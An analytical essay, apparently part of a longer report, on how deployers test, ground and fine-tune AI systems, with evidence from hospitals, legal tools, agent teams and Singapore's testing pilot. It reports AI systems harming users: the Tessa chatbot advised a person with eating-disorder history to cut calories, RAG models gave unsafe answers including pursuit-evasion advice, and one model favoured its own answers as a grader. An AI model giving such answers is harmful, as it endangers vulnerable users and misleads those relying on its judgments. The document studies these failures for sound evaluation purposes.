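Hospitals have a similar problem with tasks that depend on their own records. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test from 668,331 notes in electronic health records. Its five tasks include predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days and whether an insurer will refuse a claim. General models do well on tests of medical knowledge, but without further training both they and medical models did poorly on four of the five tasks, scoring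 from 36.6 to 71.7 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on BRIDGE, a test of 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data.

General scores mislead partly because a deployer uses a whole system, not a model alone. Benthall and Clark point out that errors compound when a task has several steps. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a four-step task correctly only 66 per cent of the time.

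Parts of a system that each work as intended can also produce a bad result together. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model writes a crisis response, so a remark about a stressful day ends in a formal report. A test of the model alone would find no fault, because the model responded sensibly to the information it received.

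How far a second AI model can replace experts in grading the answers depends on the judgment required. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether answers agreed with a reference answer. On a sample of 100, human graders reached the same verdict 95 to 96 per cent of the time.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked AI graders to choose the better of two answers to a doctor's question without a reference answer. The graders generally agreed with physicians about which of four systems was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the physicians', where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Pooling several AI graders gave −0.07. These figures are rough because,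 with only four systems to rank, one swapped pair changes the correlation by about 0.33. They suggest that a deployer still needs experts to write reference answers, but can save money on grading once it has them.

### Fewer false answers with trusted documents

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares grounding to letting a student take an exam with the book open. Errors remain possible because the search may return the wrong passages or the model may misread the right ones.

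Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from tests of legal research tools. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested its product, Lexis+ AI, and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the products look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported one. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions and answered 65 per cent accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33 per cent. All three products did better than GPT-4 working without documents.

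Thomson Reuters's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers to another 62 per cent. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often lacks the material it needs. Nearly half of its full answers contained a hallucination. A deployer that looked only at the overall hallucination rate would think the product was as reliable as Lexis+ AI.

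A library can also contain genuine documents that no longer apply. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by describing a standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The travel agency has the same problem when its files contain both this year's hotel terms and last year's.

The search method can matter as much as the model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search methods with four models and tested them on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The search methods were BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which uses vectors to compare meanings. For the two OpenAI models, the table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim the evidence didn't support.

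| Search method | Model | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | GPT-4 | 30.9 | 15.5 |
| BM25 | GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| E5 | GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| E5 | GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 |

Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 cut the error rate by more than a third with keyword search but raised it by at least 80 per cent with E5. A deployer that used E5 and switched to the newer model without testing would have made its system worse by this measure.

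Some of those extra claims may have been true but missing from the evidence. When Das and colleagues count only answers that contradict the evidence, GPT-5 with E5 has the lowest rate of the eight systems on the GDPR, at 5.3 per cent. But this stricter count deserves less weight because it is sometimes higher than the looser one, which should be impossible by definition.

Studies disagree about how grounded systems handle questions that start from a mistaken belief. Das and colleagues found high error rates on such questions, while the products that Magesh and colleagues tested were more accurate on them than on any other type of question. Both results rest on few questions, 13 in the main set of Das and colleagues and 22 in the earlier study. The travel agency can't tell from them whether its chatbot would correct a customer who wrongly thinks she has fourteen days to cancel. It could find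 out by adding a dozen messages based on mistakes like hers to its own tests.

### How documents can weaken a model's refusals

Even a carefully chosen library can make a model less safe in some respects. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

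Harmful passages account for only a small part of this, because 5.3 per cent of the retrieved sets contained any. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 11.4 per cent of the time with harmless passages and 3.6 per cent of the time with no passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers to see what had gone wrong. In one, a model used a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on avoiding pursuit. In others, models added harmful information that was not in the documents, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a direct question but not a request to summarise sources on the same subject.

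Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested possible causes separately. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with unrelated documents. All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. Documents that only shared the topic made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 less safe and Microsoft's Phi-4 slightly less safe, but the other three models gave unsafe answers about as often as usual or less often. The models were safest with unrelated documents, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the problem.

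The danger therefore depends on both the model and the contents of the deployer's library. A travel agency that stores only fare rules and hotel terms faces little risk, but a company whose chatbot can search everything its staff have written faces more, and it can't rely only on the provider's tests of the model without those documents. Such tests can also exaggerate a risk. An and colleagues found that hostile prompts that worked on a model without documents failed once it had them. Neither study covers the newest frontier models, whose safety training may hold up better when they are given documents.

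### Further training for a particular task

Fine-tuning seems most useful when the right answer depends on patterns in the deployer's own records. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a mix of internet text and clinical notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, then fine-tuned it on hospital tasks. It outperformed fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.6 to 6.8 per cent, and much larger models without fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.7 per cent.

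The small model also worked well in another health system, so some of this training was general to hospitals in Becker's sense.

Some tasks depend more on one institution's rules than on medical knowledge. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes MacBERT, a model trained on one hospital's data to sort patients' requests. With only 0.1 billion parameters, it beat the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II. The comparison was uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because neither of the other models had been trained on the hospital's data and neither was a frontier model. Still, knowledge of how a drug works isn't enough to identify which messages this hospital treats as requests for a repeat prescription.

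The case for fine-tuning is weaker when the aim is better general medical knowledge. *Medmarks* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were built from and finds gains on most of its health datasets. But in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which often came second.

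These results are compatible because fine-tuning can improve a model and still leave it behind a newer or larger one. The HIV paper warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of medical training from differences in the models' age and size. *Medmarks* leaves out several medical models because they and the general models they were built on are too old. A hospital that paid for one of those medical models would have needed a large gain in the first year or two to justify the cost.

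Fine-tuning can also damage abilities and safeguards that the provider has already paid for. The HIV paper notes that medical training can make a model forget some of its general reasoning. Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. An and colleagues tested an extreme case, Zephyr, which they describe as a version of a Mistral model "with alignment removed". Without documents, Zephyr gave unsafe answers to 38.5 per cent of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7 and 20.5 per cent for two of Mistral's own models. This shows how much safety a model can lose, but not how much an ordinary deployer would lose by accident. A deployer that fine-tunes a model should repeat the safety tests as well as the task tests, because the provider's results no longer describe the model it is using.

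### Whether better general models make this work unnecessary

General models improve so quickly that a deployer might do better to wait for the next one than to pay for improvements to the current one. Evidence from legal research partly supports this. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT and three specialised legal products on 200 questions about US law. ChatGPT scored 80 per cent for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products. The specialised products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. On a combined score, all four did better than a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

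The comparison may make the legal products look better than they are, because vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part. The questions also specified the jurisdiction to search, so the products didn't have to identify it.

ChatGPT searches the web by default, so Vals AI was comparing grounded products with one another. Some of the grounding that legal companies once had to build now comes with the general product. The work is still necessary in this case, but the provider now pays for more of it, as the theory predicts for work that is useful to many customers.

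Newer models don't necessarily make fewer errors of every kind. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented legal citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. One public tracker lists 2,203 court cases involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The growth in cases may reflect wider use and closer checking as much as the quality of the models.

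In medicine, two studies reached opposite conclusions about the same specialised product. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on 1,000 benchmark items than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer doctors' questions. According to the *Peer Review File* for the published study, a reviewer of the first version found "fundamental flaws" in its design but allowed that its basic observation might be right.

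Feng and colleagues tested newer models in June 2026 on 620 questions physicians had put to OpenEvidence. A group of 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, the share of comparisons OpenEvidence won was 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21 points lower than its share of losses. Feng and colleagues let the general models search the web but gave them little further instruction.

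OpenEvidence's lead may be overstated. The company ran the survey and supplied the questions, and only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. On questions from HealthBench, an independent benchmark, its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. Answer length also influenced the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and every system had a positive score for accuracy when its answer was longer. A hospital might therefore narrow the gap just by telling GPT-5.5 to give longer answers, which would be a simple form of adaptation.

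Feng and colleagues contrast their result with an evaluation in which 12 physicians at one institution scored general tools higher than specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical measures. The questions in that evaluation came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, so each kind of system did best on questions from its own users. People may bring different problems to each kind of tool, and a product that suits one set of questions may not suit the other. A hospital choosing between them would learn more from testing both on its own doctors' questions than from either evaluation. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that little real-world evidence exists on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

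### Errors that depend on local information

How much a better general model helps depends on why the old one was wrong. Some errors, such as faulty arithmetic or a misread sentence, come from a lack of ability. Others happen because the model doesn't have a fact, a company policy or a preference that only the deployer can supply.

| Missing element | Example at the travel agency | What a better general model can do | What the agency still has to supply |
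|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The chatbot subtracts the fee from the wrong amount | Make the mistake less often | Tests to confirm the improvement |
| Local fact | The hotel changed its deadline this morning | Search more effectively | Access to the new terms |
| Company policy | Only a manager may approve a refund after a death | Apply the rule more reliably | The rule |
| Preference | The agency wants the fee in the first sentence | Guess what most agencies would want | A decision about what it wants |

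Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave their five models 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered between 4 and 10 per cent correctly without documents, and between 82 and 92 per cent when they had the right document. Supplying the document raised accuracy by roughly 80 points, while switching from the worst model to the best would have raised it by less than 10. When distracting documents surrounded the right one, accuracy fell to between 20 and 33 per cent, so a deployer also needs a search that finds the right document and leaves out the rest.

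These were small models. A frontier model would have learned many more of the public facts, but it could not have learned unpublished ones. Benthall and Clark make this argument about business systems in general. A provider trains its model on material from general sources, so the model can learn what businesses have in common but not the private circumstances of one company.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 30 imaginary companies to test whether chatbots could follow several company policies in the same reply. Each request came with a list of what the reply should provide and avoid. Nine models made errors on 33.1 per cent of these requests. When a model has all the relevant policies and still combines them badly, a more capable model may well do better, but someone at the company still has to write the policies down and decide which prevails when two conflict.

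Deployers have different preferences, so the same answer can be right for one and wrong for another. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* gives the example of a system that summarises companies for financial professionals, which may need to answer questions about child labour or lawsuits that a general safety filter would block. One firm may allow offensive language when its system quotes social media, while another bans it from a research assistant. A better model can't settle what to allow, because that is the deployer's decision.

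Better general models can even make local work more valuable. Suppose the travel agency's chatbot makes 100 serious errors a month, 60 from a lack of ability and 40 from missing facts, policies or preferences. A new model cuts the ability errors to 15 but leaves the other 40. The agency now trusts the chatbot with twice as many conversations, so the errors double to 30 and 80. The agency has less to gain than before from working around the model's weaknesses, but twice as much to gain from supplying the missing information.

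## How much deployers test, and whether it is too little

Testing a system on its own task finds faults that general tests miss, but that doesn't mean every deployer should do more of it. If the travel agency uses a model to suggest holiday reading, a bad suggestion does almost no harm, and the right amount of testing may be close to zero. A small testing budget is therefore weak evidence that a deployer tests too little.

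A better sign of underinvestment would be a test that nobody ran even though its expected savings exceeded its cost. Whether customers' savings count depends on the standard used to judge underinvestment.

Comparing deployers can also help. Two hospitals that use the same model on similar patients run similar risks with each patient, so if only the richer one tests, money or staff probably explains the difference. If testing jumps when a change in the law makes deployers liable for more of the harm, they had probably been ignoring losses that fell on other people. Some of the jump may be waste, though, since a company worried about lawsuits may pay for tests mainly to have something to show a court.

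### Testing in American hospitals

Some of the best figures on local testing concern predictive models in US hospitals. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. They are narrower than general-purpose language models, but the economic problem is similar, because one company sells the same model to many hospitals whose patients differ.

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published a national study in the journal *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, they found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79 per cent of those got models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 per cent had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and only 44 per cent had checked for bias, such as more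 false alarms for patients of one race than another.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report later figures from the American Hospital Association's surveys in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024, and the share that had tested all or most for bias rose from 44 to 57 per cent. In 2024, another 11 per cent had tested some or a few models for accuracy, and another 17 per cent for bias. Nong's figures are close to the 2023 shares for "all or most", so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models.

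In 2024, 15 per cent of hospitals didn't know how many of their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21 per cent didn't know how many had been tested for bias. Chang and colleagues seem to include these answers in their totals. If so, only about 3 per cent of hospitals said they had tested no model for accuracy. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital, so some hospitals may not be keeping track of their testing.

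The table shows the percentage of hospitals in each group that had tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 61 | 65 | 41 | 52 |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65 | 74 | 45 | 61 |
| Rural | 57 | 60 | 37 | 50 |
| Urban | 65 | 75 | 47 | 61 |
| Independent | 44 | 41 | 30 | 31 |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66 | 76 | 46 | 62 |

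Belonging to a hospital system makes far more difference to accuracy testing than size does. In 2024, the gap in testing rates was 35 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, but only 9 points between large and small hospitals. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive models, so the slight fall in their testing rate since 2023 means little, but the 35-point gap is much too large to be an accident of sampling.

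Money also seems to affect whether hospitals test. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in Nong's study, local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. In a summary from the University of Minnesota, Nong says that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. These hospitals may therefore be less likely to test their models, even though they have more reason to doubt the fit.

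The fixed cost of a test can make testing appear to follow a hospital's resources rather than the risk to its patients. Suppose a local evaluation costs $10,000 and saves a hospital $1 per patient each year. An independent hospital with 6,000 patients would save only $6,000, so it doesn't test. A system of ten such hospitals sharing one model would save $60,000, so it tests. Both act in their own interest, though every patient faces the same risk. If each patient also bears $1 of uncompensated loss that the test would prevent, the independent hospital's test is worth $12,000 in total. That is more than the test costs, so skipping it falls short of the welfare benchmark.

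A hospital system thus solves part of the problem that travel agencies face in sharing tests, because one owner pays for the test and benefits at every site. However, the survey's wording may exaggerate the difference, because the question covers models that anyone has evaluated with data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital in a system can therefore count a test that head office ran on another hospital's patients, which may be weak evidence of how the model performs on its own patients.

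The gap between accuracy and bias testing, which shrank from 19 points in 2023 to 14 in 2024, is consistent with deployers neglecting losses borne by others. An inaccurate model wastes the hospital's own beds and staff time, while much of the harm from a biased one falls on the patients it serves badly. But bias is also harder to measure. A hospital with few patients from some group may not have enough cases to compare error rates, even if it wants to.

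The figures also do not show which models the hospitals left untested. A hospital that tests only some of its models may have chosen well if, for example, it checks its sepsis model thoroughly and skips three scheduling models. To judge whether hospitals test too little, researchers would need to know what each model is used for, how it was tested, and how much harm its mistakes could do.

Language models have since spread quickly through hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. A study of the year before found 32 per cent, but it counted only tools built into the records system, and the fairer 2025 figure to compare with it is 61 per cent. Nearly a third of hospitals had a chatbot for patients, and most of those got it from someone other than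 their records supplier. The paper reports who adopted these tools but not who tested them, so the testing rates for predictive models are an uncertain guide to how hospitals now test language models.

### Teams that build AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a model carries out a task in several steps, often using other programs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed people working on 86 others. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions on live users. Of the other five, one built a benchmark from scratch with experts and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

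A team without a benchmark may still check its agent carefully. In the survey, 74 per cent of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation said that people checked the agent's output. With so few answers, the true share among similar teams could be from about 60 to 90 per cent. About half used a second AI model as a judge, usually alongside human review. Many teams also limit what an agent can do. One agent writes reports about software faults for engineers to read but can't change the live system.

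Deployers can check each output instead of testing in advance, and which takes less time depends mostly on volume. Suppose an expert spends two minutes on each of 1,000 outputs a month, or about 33 hours. If building a test set takes 100 hours and lets the team halve its checking, the team recovers that time in six months. With 100 outputs a month it would take five years, longer than any model is likely to last. In the survey, 43 per cent of systems served only hundreds of users, so some teams without a benchmark may have made the right choice.

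The teams' reasons support parts of the training theory. Some said a useful test set would take months of collecting and labelling data. Others customise their agent for each client, so a test written for one client doesn't suit the next. In Becker's terms, this work is specific, and the team can't spread its cost over many customers. One team that automates requests to health insurers for approval of treatment learns of mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

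Model turnover also discourages investment, as the theory predicts. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without fine-tuning, and teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning was costly to repeat whenever a provider changed its model. One team kept an old model running beside the new one because the upgrade broke parts of its system.

These deployers seem to take more care when mistakes would be more serious. Teams often release an agent to their own staff first, where errors matter less and experts are nearby. Agents that serve customers tend to follow narrower scripts, with human approval at important steps. This is evidence against general neglect, but it comes from a favourable sample. Pan and colleagues found participants through their professional networks and events for people who build agents, and studied systems that had already reached users. They warn against treating their figures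 as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is unlikely to include a small firm that bought a chatbot and switched it on.

### What a local evaluation costs

Singapore has produced some of the few figures on the effort needed to test a finished system. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of the country's digital regulator, matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and an airport's chatbot. Many of the evaluations took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Computing costs appear to have been small.

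At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, a typical evaluation would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many people use the system. Suppose the travel agency handles 3,000 chats a month, keeps its model for a year and loses $50 on each serious error. A $10,000 evaluation then pays for itself if the resulting repairs prevent 200 errors, or one in every 180 chats. An agency with 300 chats a month would have to prevent one in every 18 chats. If each error also costs customers $50, the evaluation meets the welfare benchmark by preventing half as many errors in both cases.

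Most of the work goes into preparation. Thirteen of the 17 deployers had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Changi General Hospital had old patient records, but people had to annotate them again before the testers could use them. The testers also found that deployers underestimated how much time their own experts would have to spend. The hospital can get software and attack prompts from an outside firm, but it still has to provide a doctor who knows what a good summary contains.

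Most testers used a few hundred cases, and evaluations of that size catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects 1 per cent of answers, 300 random cases have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. If it affects 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent. One of the testing firms, Guardrails AI, wrote in the foundation's report that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. That would actually take about 92,000 prompts, and 10,000 would give only a 63 per cent chance. To find rare faults, testers therefore need to aim at likely weak points, as several in the pilot did by simulating unusual or hostile customers.

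The pilot provides data on the costs of testing but not on its benefits, because the foundation chose not to see the test results. Its report therefore can't show how many serious faults the testers found or what repairing them saved. The deployers were also volunteers, and 16 of the 17 applications were already live. Their participation shows that outside testing is practical at this price, but not that other companies would benefit from buying it.

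A successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has matched more deployers with testers since July 2025. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, reports that the sandbox's projects include sensitive uses in healthcare and recruitment, as well as services involving minors. The AI Verify Foundation says that taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval, so deployers who join must expect to gain something from the testing or from being seen to test.

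### The Tessa chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities wrote its conversations, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. Its answers came from a script, so the researchers could read in advance everything it might say.

The team behind Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, still found mistakes once people used it. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team replaced many cheerful replies with neutral ones and used software that judged a message's tone to choose a more fitting answer.

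This monitoring took little staff time. Seven team members divided up the transcripts each month, covering more than 52,000 comments from 2,409 users. They spent at most 60 hours reading over six months, and held eight one-hour meetings to discuss what they had found. They read about 2,500 lines an hour, so they must have been skimming. Even so, they found only a few minor errors in more than 26,000 user comments received after most of the repairs.

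The researchers also ran a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, so Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots ever get. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that concern about weight and shape fell somewhat more among women who used Tessa than among women on a waiting list, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation after both three and six months. Tessa users' odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were also about twice as high.

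In February 2022, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) put Tessa, a chatbot run by Cass, on its website. NEDA was the deployer, though it paid nothing for the service. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, later in 2022. Tessa could then write answers that no researcher had seen, so the trial results no longer described the product that visitors were using.

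Problems with Tessa surfaced well before the scandal. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged a user to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, advice that can harm people with eating disorders. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says this answer came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also told Michigan Public (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023) that NEDA reported a faulty answer from the generative feature in early 2023. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

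In late May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline drew attention to its chatbot, Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

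NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. Rauws says the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, while Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Neither news report quotes the contract. Thompson's first statements support her claim that NEDA did not know. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), she still calls Tessa a "closed product" and suggests that hostile users may have tricked it.

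Some later writers have questioned whether the original Tessa was as controlled as its makers said. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it was never truly rule-based, because it already contained an AI algorithm, and cites the reply about "great qualities" as evidence. But Chan and colleagues' account suggests that the fixed script produced that reply and that the algorithm was part of the repair. The algorithm helped choose among prewritten answers but couldn't compose diet advice.

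A little testing and monitoring could have protected Tessa's users. Thompson said that "off messaging" made up 0.1 per cent of more than 25,000 messages, or roughly 25 of them. A reviewer who read 300 messages at random would probably have missed it, but a tester who asked about losing weight, as Maxwell did, might have found it within minutes. Regular monitoring would also have taken little time. NEDA counted 5,289 people who had used Tessa. If they wrote as much as the users in the research, reading all their conversations at the researchers' pace would have taken about 130 hours, or less than nine hours a month.

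How the two organisations divided the work made such a check less likely. Cass made a general improvement for many clients, but only someone who understood eating disorders could judge whether it was safe for this one. NEDA had access to that expertise but says it didn't know there was anything new to test. NEDA paid nothing, so a safer Tessa would have earned Cass no extra revenue from NEDA, although Cass still had a reputation to protect.

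### What the evidence supports

Tessa is a strong example of too little testing. Nobody seems to have spent a few hours asking it about dieting, which would have been worthwhile even by the narrowest benchmark, the deployer's own interest, because NEDA could have avoided losing the service and having to apologise in public. But people know about Tessa because it went wrong, and a single failure can't show how often deployers skip tests that would have saved more than they cost. The surveys can't show this either, because they don't record what the missing tests would have saved.

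The hospital figures only partly meet the test of comparing similar deployers. Independent hospitals check their models much less than hospitals that belong to a system, and nothing suggests that their patients face smaller risks. But independent hospitals spread the fixed cost of testing over fewer patients, which could explain the gap even if every hospital is acting in its own interest. The case for underinvestment is therefore stronger by the welfare benchmark than by the hospital's own interest, since patients at an independent hospital lose protection because their hospital can't share the cost. The size of that loss depends on what the tests would have found.

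None of these studies shows that new rules or liability caused a jump in testing. Chang and colleagues report a 13-point rise in the share of hospitals that test most of their models for bias, but the share that tests at least some models barely changed, from 73 to 74 per cent. They don't trace the rise to any rule, which would require comparing hospitals that a new rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't.

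The joint-profit benchmark is the hardest to apply, because it requires knowing how much a provider gains when a deployer tests. Neither the hospital surveys nor the interviews with agent teams measure this, so we can't use them to determine whether more testing would raise the combined profit of providers and deployers, even where it would clearly benefit patients or customers.

### Missing skills, inattention and waiting

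Deployers may test too little because they don't know how, rather than because they can leave the cost to others. Most of the Singapore deployers had trouble with test data, and Nong's study found that hospitals with more technical expertise evaluate more. Both findings suggest that some deployers lack the skill to test. If a hospital has no one who can run a test, heavier liability would do little except perhaps persuade it to stop using the model. Shared test sets or paid experts would help more. If free help led such hospitals to test without any change in the law, that would be good evidence that skill was the obstacle.

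Deployers may also test too little because of inattention. Up to a fifth of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models, and NEDA says it didn't know its chatbot had changed. Suppliers could fix such cases cheaply by sending a notice. But inattention isn't entirely separate from cost-shifting, because an organisation that would bear the full loss from a bad model has more reason to find out what it is running.

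Some deployers may be waiting for better models, which can be rational. Suppose an evaluation costs $10,000 and saves $1,500 a month, and a new model will arrive in three months. If the same tests work on the new model, waiting gives up $4,500 and saves almost nothing. If half the work has to be repeated, testing now costs an extra $5,000 and saves $4,500, so waiting is slightly better.

The excuse is more convincing for fine-tuning than for tests, because a deployer usually loses its fine-tuning when the model is retired but can reuse most of its tests. Pan and colleagues found, however, that evaluations, like prompts, can become tied to the behaviour of a particular model. Even so, a deployer that waits for the next model will need some test to decide whether that model is good enough to use.

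## Prices, contracts and services that move the cost

When the travel agency opens an account with a provider, it accepts standard terms that a small customer can't expect to negotiate. Those terms leave the agency with most of the deployment-specific work and most of the losses if the work goes wrong. Prices influence which kind of work the agency does, and it may be able to hand some of that work to the provider's engineers or a specialist vendor.

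### What providers promise about accuracy

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees its business customers that a model's answers will be right. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to evaluate whether outputs suit their use, decide where a person should review them, and warn their own users to check factual claims. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and disclaims fitness for any particular purpose. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 divided the work the same way and guaranteed only that the service would match its documentation.

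Both companies also limit what a customer can recover. Anthropic excludes lost profits and damage to goodwill, and it caps most other losses at the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, even if it was negligent. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A newer agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* still lists the cap as twelve months' payments.

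For a small deployer, a year's fees can be very small. Suppose the travel agency handles 3,000 chats a month, each using 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the agency pays about 2 cents a chat, or $700 a year. If each serious error costs it $50, the cap would cover 14 errors. The agency would probably recover nothing for a wrong answer anyway, since the contract doesn't guarantee correct answers. If token prices halve, the cap halves too, but a mistaken refund still costs the same amount.

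The provider's financial interest in the agency's accuracy is therefore mostly its profit on future sales, much as Tsoy assumes.

### Which losses the indemnities cover

Providers protect their customers against one kind of loss, which is legal claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, such as a copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all indemnify business customers against these claims, meaning they promise to defend the customer and pay what a court awards. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude test versions of its products from the indemnity. Google's wording, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, covers only paid use of services on a published list, so a deployer using free credits has no protection.

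The table shows how typical losses at the travel agency would fall under terms like these.

| Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| A publisher sues over text that the model wrote and the agency used unchanged | Provider, if the agency met the conditions |
| A publisher sues because of material the agency supplied | Agency |
| The chatbot promises a refund the agency doesn't owe, and the agency pays it | Agency |
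| Bad publicity costs the agency bookings | Agency |
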